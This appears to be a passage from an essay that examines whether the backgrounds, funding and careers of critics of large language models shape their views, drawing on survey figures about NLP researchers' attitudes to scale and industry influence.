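If developers' backgrounds and interests help explain why they like large models, the same is true of critics who dislike them. Linguists, for example, have expertise that the field needs less if a program can learn language from raw text, and Emily Bender, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, is a professor of linguistics. In the survey, people who thought linguistic structure was necessary were also more likely to object to the focus on scale, with a correlation of 0.34. But expertise would explain this as well as self-interest would, because someone who has studied language for decades may know of real problems that large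 models don't address.

Other critics also have interests. Gaël Varoquaux, the lead author of the paper against the "bigger-is-better" paradigm, helped create scikit-learn, a free library of mostly small, traditional methods like those his paper defends. He also co-founded a company based on the library. Balkrishna Rao, who contributed to India's frugal AI framework, has written a book on frugal engineering, and the framework would create demand for that expertise. Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, opened with grants from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. Foundations that want to limit the power of technology companies may be more willing to fund research that criticises those companies, just as companies may prefer research that praises their products.

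The critics may still be right. Varoquaux may have worked on small methods because he had already seen how well they performed, and others can check his comparisons with larger models. Critics who object when an argument is dismissed because of the interests of the person making it should not dismiss developers' arguments for that reason.

Individual facts like these also can't show how critics' interests affect their conclusions in general. That would require comparing the funding and careers of researchers who studied the same question and reached opposite answers. Knowing whether any of them changed their minds after changing jobs would help too.

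The critics are also a more varied group than the best-known among them. In the survey, 72% of respondents thought NLP focused too much on scale, and 67% of respondents were men. Assuming that those who declined to answer were evenly spread, at least 58% of the men must have held that view, even if every other respondent held it too. Men would therefore make up at least 39 of every 72 people who held it.

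It would also be a mistake to assume that an industry researcher who defends large models is protecting an employer. Academics were much more likely than people in industry to say that private firms had too much influence over the field (82% against 58%), but most of the industry respondents still criticised the influence of firms like the ones that paid them. Members of a group can also hold the same view for different reasons or reject it altogether. In 2025, when Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, he said publicly that scaling up large language models would not produce human-level AI, even though Meta was spending billions of dollars on them.
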